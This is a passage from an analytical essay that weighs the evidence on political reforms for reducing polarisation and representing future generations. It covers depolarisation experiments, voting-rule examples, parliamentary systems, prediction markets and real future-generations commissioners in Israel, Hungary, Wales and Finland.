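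An assembly has too few members to reduce national polarisation through its effect on them alone. If an assembly of 100 people warmed each member's feelings towards the other side by 20 points, which would be a very large effect, the average in a country of 50 million adults would rise by only 0.00004 points. An assembly therefore has to change people who never attend it, perhaps by settling a dispute that the parties could not settle or by setting an example. We cannot learn whether this happens by studying only the participants.

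Van der Veen's own later work raises another doubt. In his master's thesis (2021), he found that polarisation had risen among elites but had oscillated or declined among the public. If that is right, politicians are the people who most need to sit down with their opponents, and a lottery among ordinary citizens will select very few politicians.

### Changing one mind at a time

Experiments on individuals provide much stronger evidence, because researchers can assign people to a treatment at random. In the largest, academics and campaigners entered short treatments, such as videos and messages, in a contest, and researchers tested 25 of them on about 32,000 Americans (Voelkel et al., 2024, *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, *Science*). Many of the treatments reduced hostility, and messages about identities that both sides share were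 among the most effective.

Several treatments also lowered support for undemocratic practices, but the most effective were different ones, which corrected people's mistaken beliefs about what the other side thinks or warned them about the collapse of democracy. Getting people to like each other more and getting them to respect democratic rules seem to be partly separate problems.

Grossmann (2023), in *How to reduce partisan animosity*, introduced an interview about the project with the good news that the effects had lasted. Later evidence is less encouraging. Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2025), in *Why Depolarization is Hard*, pooled 77 treatments from 25 published studies and found an average improvement of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. Three-quarters of it had gone after a week, according to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), which leaves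 little more than one point. Within two weeks almost nothing remained. (Both accounts could be true, since a very large sample can detect a small remnant of the original effect.)

The researchers then tried to strengthen the approach by giving several treatments at once in an experiment with 3,500 people, and by repeating treatments over time in another with more than 5,000. Neither change produced substantially larger or longer-lasting effects. The researchers still regard real dialogue as the most effective tool, which gives some support to the case for assemblies, but they agree that it is difficult to provide on a large scale.

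It is unclear whether a lasting reduction in polarisation would make democracy safer. Earlier American experiments had reduced hostility with little or no effect on support for democratic norms. Lars Erik Berntzen, a political scientist at the University of Bergen, and his colleagues repeated the test in nine democracies with about 18,000 people. They told a third of the participants that supporters of rival parties have a lot in common, and asked them to write down at least three similarities. On average, this warmed participants' feelings towards supporters of their least-liked party by almost four points. The effect was about ten points in Britain, and there was none in France, Spain or Brazil.

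People who had done the exercise were less willing to discriminate against opponents, and more supportive of universal suffrage and of their opponents' right to stand in elections. These benefits did not appear in the United States, and several attitudes worsened in Italy.

In AlphaGalileo's *Is Political Polarization Dangerous?*, a 2026 press release about the study, Berntzen concludes that too much polarisation is dangerous, which is reasonable for several of the countries. He also says that a shift of three to ten points matches the growth of American polarisation over recent decades, but Boxell and colleagues' figures put that growth at nearly 29 points. The release leaves out what may be the most relevant result for s-risks, that support for aggression against opponents did not change, perhaps because so few people supported it to begin with. People also did not become less tolerant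 of politicians who break the rules.

Holliday and colleagues infer from their results that lasting change will have to come from politicians' behaviour and from the incentives that reward conflict. This is partly an argument by elimination, and the failure of short videos does not show that constitutional reform works. The evidence on incentives is modest. Cruz and colleagues cite a study that found more moderate behaviour among legislators under California's primary system, in which all candidates compete together and the top two advance. They also describe an experiment in which bipartisan television advertisements made Americans more open to talking across party lines but did not significantly reduce their hostility.

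### One election, three winners

The bias towards voting reform that Baumann warns against is understandable, because voting rules are so easy to describe and compare. But the comparison often fails to produce a winner, as a small example shows. Suppose that 100 voters choose between three candidates:

- 40 voters prefer A, then B, then C.
- 35 voters prefer C, then B, then A.
- 25 voters prefer B, then C, then A.

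Under first-past-the-post, A wins with 40 votes, although the other 60 voters like A least. Under instant-runoff voting, B has the fewest first choices and is eliminated. B's 25 votes pass to C, who beats A by 60 to 40. But B would beat either rival in a two-candidate race, A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35.

Approval voting can elect any of the three candidates, depending on how many each voter approves. If everyone approves only their favourite, A wins. If B's supporters also approve C and nobody else approves a second candidate, C wins with 60 approvals. If everyone approves their top two, B wins with all 100.

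Voters can also change the result by misstating their preferences. If eight of A's supporters rank B first in the instant-runoff election, the first count becomes 32 for A, 33 for B and 35 for C. A then drops out and B wins, a result those eight voters prefer to a victory for C.

If A and C lead two hostile camps and both camps find B acceptable, a rule that elects B is probably best for calming politics. But the rankings alone don't show whether B is such a compromise. B may be the least known of the three, and 75 voters wanted someone else. Some methods always elect a candidate who beats every rival head to head, but no country elects its national parliament that way, so there is no track record of whether they reduce hostility.

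Proportional representation avoids the question of who should win a single seat, but a similar question arises after the election, when parties form a government. If three parties win 40%, 35% and 25% of the seats, none has a majority but any two together do, so the smallest may decide who governs. This could encourage moderation, but it could also infuriate supporters of the largest party if it ends up in opposition.

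### Parliaments and presidents

Baumann considers the case for parliamentary over presidential government in chapter 9 of *Avoiding the Worst* (2022). Parties cannot share a presidency, so a presidential election gives them a strong reason to treat each other as enemies. The president and the legislature can each claim a mandate from the voters, and neither can easily remove the other when they disagree. A parliament can dismiss a prime minister at any time by a simple vote, which matters if the main worry is a malevolent leader.

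John Gerring, Strom Thacker and Carola Moreno compared countries on fourteen indicators of political, economic and human development in *Are Parliamentary Systems Better?* (2009). Parliamentary countries tended to do better, especially on the economic and human indicators.

This is decent evidence about the quality of government, but Gerring and his co-authors did not measure how party supporters feel about each other. The effect of a constitution is also hard to separate from everything else about a country. Many presidential systems are in Latin America, while many parliamentary ones are in Western Europe or former British colonies. Statistical controls can adjust for some, but probably not all, of the differences in wealth and history. Countries rarely switch systems, so researchers have few chances to observe the same country under both.

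Estimates of affective polarisation only loosely fit the theory that parliamentary systems are less polarised. The Netherlands, Belgium and Japan have parliamentary governments and low scores, but the presidential Philippines also has a low score, and parliamentary Hungary has a high one. Hungary also illustrates the risk from malevolent or merely ambitious leaders. A prime minister with a large, loyal majority faces fewer obstacles than a president with a hostile legislature, and Viktor Orbán used a two-thirds majority to replace the constitution in 2011. Countries that already have a parliamentary system may benefit more from strong courts than from anything in this comparison.

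### Manners, and reforms that backfire

Baumann thinks norms of debate matter as much as formal rules. Besides charity and careful research, he would like people to hold balanced views rather than extreme or one-sided ones. Such norms get less attention than voting systems because their effects are harder to study. Researchers can compare the years before and after a new electoral law, but changes in norms have no clear date, and experimenters cannot randomly assign norms to parliaments.

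Researchers can still study parts of the problem. Cruz and colleagues cite an analysis of speeches in the US Congress that found a striking increase in partisan language since the 1990s. They also describe a field experiment in Mexico, where voters tended to react badly to unwelcome information about politicians they supported. Asking them beforehand not to respond emotionally or politicise the information reversed that backlash. This is close to the kind of norm Baumann has in mind, though a researcher's request to voters is very different from a habit that politicians keep up when an election is at stake. Social media discourages such a habit because politicians' posts attacking the other side are especially likely to spread.

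Attempts to improve political norms can backfire, just as formal reforms can. People who are shown social media content from the other side without choosing it may become more hostile. Appeals to a shared identity were among the most successful treatments in the experiments, but they can create a new group of outsiders. Two parties that made peace by uniting against immigrants or a foreign rival would score better on a feeling thermometer, but someone trying to prevent extreme suffering should count this outcome as a loss. When testing a reform, they should therefore measure attitudes to outsiders as well as to the other party.

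## Whether future generations can be represented

For this reform, the overview refers readers to a companion essay that Baumann had posted twelve days earlier. Baumann (2020), in *Representing future generations in the political process*, starts from the fact that our decisions affect people who have no power over them because they do not exist yet. He considers four explanations of why politics neglects the long term:

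- Politicians want to be re-elected, so they do what is popular now.
- Other distortions, such as media attention, favour short-term issues.
- Democracy works as intended, but voters don't care much about what happens after they and their children are dead.
- Voters do care, but they follow their own values instead of asking what future people will want.

Baumann mostly sets aside elections and the media, because he regards them as separate from the question of representation. Politicians with better incentives might serve the long-term wishes of today's voters and still give future people no say. He also doubts that elections explain much, since second-term American presidents cannot run again and don't seem noticeably more far-sighted. This is thin evidence, because second-term presidents still have to work with a Congress that faces elections, and they usually want their party to win the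 next election.

Baumann's list of causes omits voters' distrust of long-term policies, which may be important. Jacobs and Matthews asked 1,213 Americans about a pension reform that would impose costs now to avoid larger ones later. According to John, in *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?*, impatience did not explain much of the opposition. People mainly doubted that the reform would work and that later politicians would stick to it. Such voters need commitments that are hard to break more than they need a representative for future generations.

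### A bargain between generations

Baumann's main argument for representation is that generations can cooperate. If each generation gives some weight to what later generations will want, and they give some weight to its wishes in return, all may do better than if each followed only its own values. On this view, we should consider future people because we would have wanted past people to consider us.

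The bargain is lopsided, though. Baumann notes that people's values mostly concern what happens in their own time, so we can do a lot for our descendants but almost nothing for our ancestors. Future people also cannot punish us for cheating. The argument will therefore appeal mostly to people who already think they should treat others as they would like to be treated.

His other arguments don't depend on reciprocity. Adding future people's values to a democratic compromise makes it more likely to include the right values, and some policies are good by many different standards. Representation might also prevent a moral catastrophe that the public currently accepts. Our descendants may condemn slaughterhouses as we condemn the slavery that past generations tolerated. A government that had to consider our descendants' views might end such practices sooner.

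### Promises, and extra votes for the young

Baumann cites an overview of 33 institutions and policies meant to help future generations, many of them weak. One option is to write a commitment into the constitution, but Germany did this for animal protection in 2002 and, he says, little changed. Politicians can also easily claim that whatever they already wanted is good for future generations, since nobody can contradict them.

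Another idea is to give younger people more votes, because they will live with the results for longer. MacAskill (2019), in *Age-Weighted Voting*, suggested six votes for people aged 18 to 27, five for those aged 28 to 37, and so on down to one for those 68 and over. This would lower the effective median age of American voters from 55 to 40. It would also treat people equally over a lifetime, if they lived through every age group.

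Baumann is sceptical of unequal votes because he thinks they would invite misuse, while "one man, one vote" is easy to agree on and defend. The evidence also supports his doubts. John found about as many studies in which older people were less patient as studies in which they were more patient, and other studies found no relationship. The likely gain is small for a change as large as overturning equal suffrage, since in an analysis of 305 Swiss referendums, a 20-year-old was 10% more likely than an 80-year-old to vote for the environment.

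### A market in hindsight

Baumann is most enthusiastic about a proposal by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Every year, pollsters would ask the public whether policies from 10, 20 or 30 years earlier were mistakes. A sponsor would subsidise prediction markets on the answers to future surveys. Someone opposing a bill could then point out that traders expect people to regret it in 20 years.

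Christiano made the proposal in a comment under MacAskill's post and thought a philanthropist could start it for a few million dollars, without changing any law. The first market could predict next year's survey, and later ones could predict surveys further in the future. A commenter objected that people might answer strategically. Someone in 2045 who wanted more immigration might say that the country had admitted too few people in 2025, whatever they really thought. The reply was that strategic answers do little harm if the survey sticks to broad questions, because people who want more of something now usually think there was too little of it before.

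Baumann also describes a tradable security that every citizen would receive. In 2119, people would rate from 0 to 10 how much they approved of what their predecessors had done over the previous century, and the security would pay out according to that rating.

Suppose it pays $10 per point, and a new policy raises the expected rating from 6 to 7. The expected payout rises by $10. Discounted at 3% a year over 100 years, that gain is worth $10 ÷ 1.03^100 = $10 ÷ 19.2, or about $0.52 today.

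Holders could collect the 52-cent gain well before 2119, because the price should rise as soon as traders notice the policy. But 52 cents won't persuade many voters. Someone who would pay an extra dollar in tax under the policy would still lose 48 cents, and their vote is very unlikely to decide the outcome. An investor who had bought ten million of the securities would gain $5.2 million and might hire lobbyists. The scheme would therefore motivate a few large holders far more than the public.

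The price would also be hard to interpret. With an expected rating of 6, the security is worth $3.12. If the discount rate rose to 4% and expectations about 2119 stayed the same, it would be worth $1.19.

Interest-bearing stakes would solve that problem. The issuer would invest the money behind each security at the start, and the holder's eventual payout would include the interest. At 3% interest, each point would pay about $192 in 2119, which is worth $10 now. The price would be $60 for an expected rating of 6 and $70 for a rating of 7, whatever the interest rate. In a prediction market, interest would also compensate traders for tying up their money until the contract settles. The drawback is that the issuer would have to set aside up to $5 billion today for 50 million citizens, compared with about $260 million without interest.

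Even then, traders would have little reason to correct mistakes. Someone who rightly expects a 7 when the price implies a 6 would earn 17% more than the normal return, but if the price stays wrong until the market pays out a century later, that is only about 0.16 percentage points a year. Baumann is unsure how well such markets would work over 100 years. Subsidized markets on surveys 10 or 20 years ahead look much more practical.

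### Four institutions and a delayed pension

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, John and MacAskill rely more on people whose job is to think about the future. They propose three advisory reforms that they think governments could adopt immediately.

One advisory reform is to set up research institutes inside government. The American Office of Technology Assessment produced 750 studies between 1972 and 1995, and one analysis found that its work on synthetic fuels had helped save about $60 billion, but Congress still abolished it. Another is a futures assembly, a permanent citizens' assembly of 50 to 250 people who would advise on behalf of future generations, serve for about two years and earn roughly what legislators earn. A third is the posterity impact statement, which legislators would have to publish for any bill with significant effects beyond the next few years. In a strict version,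 they would also pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage.

Their fourth proposal, for the coming decades or centuries, is an upper house of parliament devoted to future generations. Its members would be drawn by lot, and no bill could become law without the house's consent. Members' pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out decades later.

The pension resembles Baumann's security, but it concentrates the reward on decision-makers. Discounted at 3% a year, a bonus of $100,000 in 30 years is worth about $41,000 today, which is enough for a legislator to take into account.

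John applies the same idea to an assembly of people under 40, who are likely to live long enough to enjoy a bonus 30 years later. The assembly sitting at that time would set the bonus. Since its own bonuses would depend on the assembly after it, each would have a reason to reward whatever the next was likely to approve of, and the chain could in theory extend members' horizon indefinitely. It could also go wrong, because nothing in the scheme ties the rewards to anybody's welfare. If every assembly expects the next to reward generosity to a particular industry or religion, each will reward it too.

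Neither the upper house nor the youth assembly exists. The evidence on real institutions concerns more modest bodies.

### What happened to the existing institutions

*Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) counts 19 parliamentary bodies set up for the future or future generations, of which 15 are still active. *Democratic Governance for the Future* (Rose and Hoffmann, 2026) describes the best-known cases in detail.

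| Institution | Years | Resources | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commissioner for Future Generations | 2001–2006 | Up to 4 staff, about €400,000 a year | Delaying bills while preparing an opinion |
| Hungary's Ombudsman for Future Generations | 2008–2011 as an independent office | 35 staff, just under €1 million a year | Suspending environmentally harmful regulations until a legal review |
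| Future Generations Commissioner for Wales | Since 2016 | 27 staff, about £1.6 million a year | Making public bodies justify any refusal to follow recommendations |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Since 1993 | 17 MPs and 4 civil servants, about €70,000 a year for research | Drafting resolutions that bind the government if parliament passes them |

Shlomo Shoham, a former judge, was the only person to hold the Israeli post. He could propose laws as well as delay them, and Rose and Hoffmann report that 93 of his office's 166 legislative initiatives succeeded, including a law against air pollution. To speed up a law on teaching disabled children in ordinary schools, he informally threatened to use his power of delay. He was careful not to overuse the threat, since a simple majority could abolish his office. Parliament left the post vacant when his term ended and formally abolished it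 in 2010, after complaints about its cost and about an unelected expert interfering with elected members.

Hungary's ombudsman, Sándor Fülöp, could also bring laws before the Constitutional Court. He stopped a planning change in Budapest that would have increased pollution, made a factory comply with noise limits and secured state funding for agricultural gene collections. Removing him took a two-thirds vote of parliament, which protected him well until Orbán had that majority. In 2011, Orbán's coalition put the ombudsman under another commissioner, whose agreement he needed before he could act. Fülöp resigned in 2012.

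The Welsh commissioner has much less power but was involved in a larger decision. In 2019, the Welsh government cancelled a £1.4 billion motorway around Newport after the commissioner at the time, Sophie Howe, argued that it was incompatible with the Well-being of Future Generations Act. According to Averchenkova and colleagues, the first minister publicly confirmed that the Act had been instrumental in the decision.

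Official evaluations are less favourable. Rose and Hoffmann quote the Auditor General's 2025 finding that the Act "is not driving the system-wide change that was intended", although it affects conversations and some planning. A parliamentary committee agreed in March 2026 that progress was too slow. The Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026), which summarises the committee's report, adds that public bodies still put short-term budget pressures first and that the Act has no power to hold them to account. The Caerphilly Observer, a local newspaper, reported a warning from committee member Mick Antoniw that the Act could become a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise".

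The commissioner's own figures look much better. Future Generations Cymru's *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) reports that 86% of stakeholders surveyed had a positive impression of the office and over 80% had a good understanding of the Act. But these stakeholders deal with the office, and the parliamentary committee found that public awareness was low.

Finland's committee mainly responds to a report on the future that the government must write once per parliamentary term, and it doesn't handle ordinary bills. Rose and Hoffmann describe its influence on decisions as indirect and weak, and they don't name a law that it changed. But it trains politicians to think ahead, and two long-standing members later became prime minister.

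Four cases are too few to show that a body for future generations cannot both have power and survive, though John and MacAskill recommend soft powers partly because of this apparent trade-off. Orbán was weakening many checks on his government at the time, so an ombudsman with weaker powers might not have kept his independence either. The Hungarian case is particularly discouraging for Baumann's purposes because it suggests that such an institution is vulnerable to the sort of leader he fears.

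Most of these achievements also help people who are already alive, such as disabled pupils and people living near a noisy factory. Shoham agreed to represent today's children as well as the unborn. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, says that the European Commission's 2026 strategy on intergenerational fairness also concentrates largely on young people alive now. Helping living people is good politics, because they can defend the institution. It also means that the record provides very little evidence about whether anyone can represent people in 2119.

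### Whose approval counts

A deeper problem is that our choices affect what future people will value. Baumann imagines a world divided between a Red and a Blue ideology, where either side could win permanently. Whichever side wins, future people will share its ideology and approve of the outcome, so we cannot use their approval to choose between the two.

The problem is even worse for the 100-year security. Suppose people would rate the past at 9 after a permanent victory by either side, but only at 5 in a free society that was still arguing about it. Choosing lock-in would then raise the expected payout by $40, worth about $2.08 today, and investors would profit from the outcome Baumann most wants to avoid. A dictator who controlled the schools or the survey could produce a rating of 10.

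Baumann recognises that future people's approval could be won by brainwashing and propaganda. He suggests combining approval with other measures, such as how well future people are doing and whether they form their judgements freely. That would help, since a free society would score better than a brainwashed one. But someone today would have to decide how much each measure counts, and that decision would bring in the present values the scheme was supposed to look beyond. Shoham's more modest approach was to oppose decisions that would greatly narrow later generations' choices, which at least counts against both permanent victories.

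Our choices also affect who will exist. If humanity dies out, nobody will be alive in 2119 to object, and if it expands, there will be many more people to survey. Baumann asks whether we should cooperate with people who will exist only if we decide in their favour, and leaves the question to population ethics, the branch of philosophy that deals with creating new lives. The question matters a great deal to his suffering-focused readers. If most people surveyed were glad to be alive, approval could be high for a decision that had also created a miserable minority, while people who never existed because of a different decision could not object to it.

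### Unnecessary or impossible?

Baumann regards political will as the biggest practical obstacle. One objection is that people who care enough about the future to create an institution for it may not need one, while people who don't care will never agree to it. He partly accepts this, noting that concern for a group may lead to institutions rather than the reverse, and that commissions for animal welfare have been useful but often limited in effect.

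The record suggests a position between the two. Israel's parliament created its commissioner with broad support, although only one member had championed the idea, and Hungary's parliament approved the ombudsman almost unanimously. In a survey of six countries that Averchenkova and colleagues cite, over 75% of people supported institutions of this kind. Many people apparently care somewhat about the future, enough to support an office when it requires no sacrifice from them but not always enough to defend it when it blocks something they want. An institution can help such people, as a savings plan helps someone who means to save but keeps forgetting, provided it is slightly harder to abolish than to ignore.

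MacAskill also suggests winning over reluctant voters by delaying the start. A rule that took effect in 20 years would have little effect on today's older voters, but opponents would have those 20 years to repeal it.

### Future people may be no kinder

Baumann's remaining worry is that future people may be more nationalistic than we are, or hold values we would find repugnant. This follows from his concern about efficient government serving bad values. If representing future people means leaving them richer and more powerful, they may use those resources to cause more suffering, just as economic and technological progress made factory farming possible. The hope that they would restrain our atrocities depends on moral progress, which nobody can guarantee.

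Representing future generations may leave out some of those who can suffer. Baumann says we can realistically represent only future moral agents, meaning those who can make moral judgements. Animals cannot fill in a survey about the policies of the past century, and artificial minds might not be allowed to.

Baumann still thinks the benefits probably outweigh these risks, especially if reformers take care to avoid them. Given his priorities, those precautions would have to include naming animals and artificial minds in an institution's mandate from the beginning. A commissioner could then at least investigate how they were being treated, which no market in human approval would do. Germany's experience suggests that the wording alone would not achieve much.
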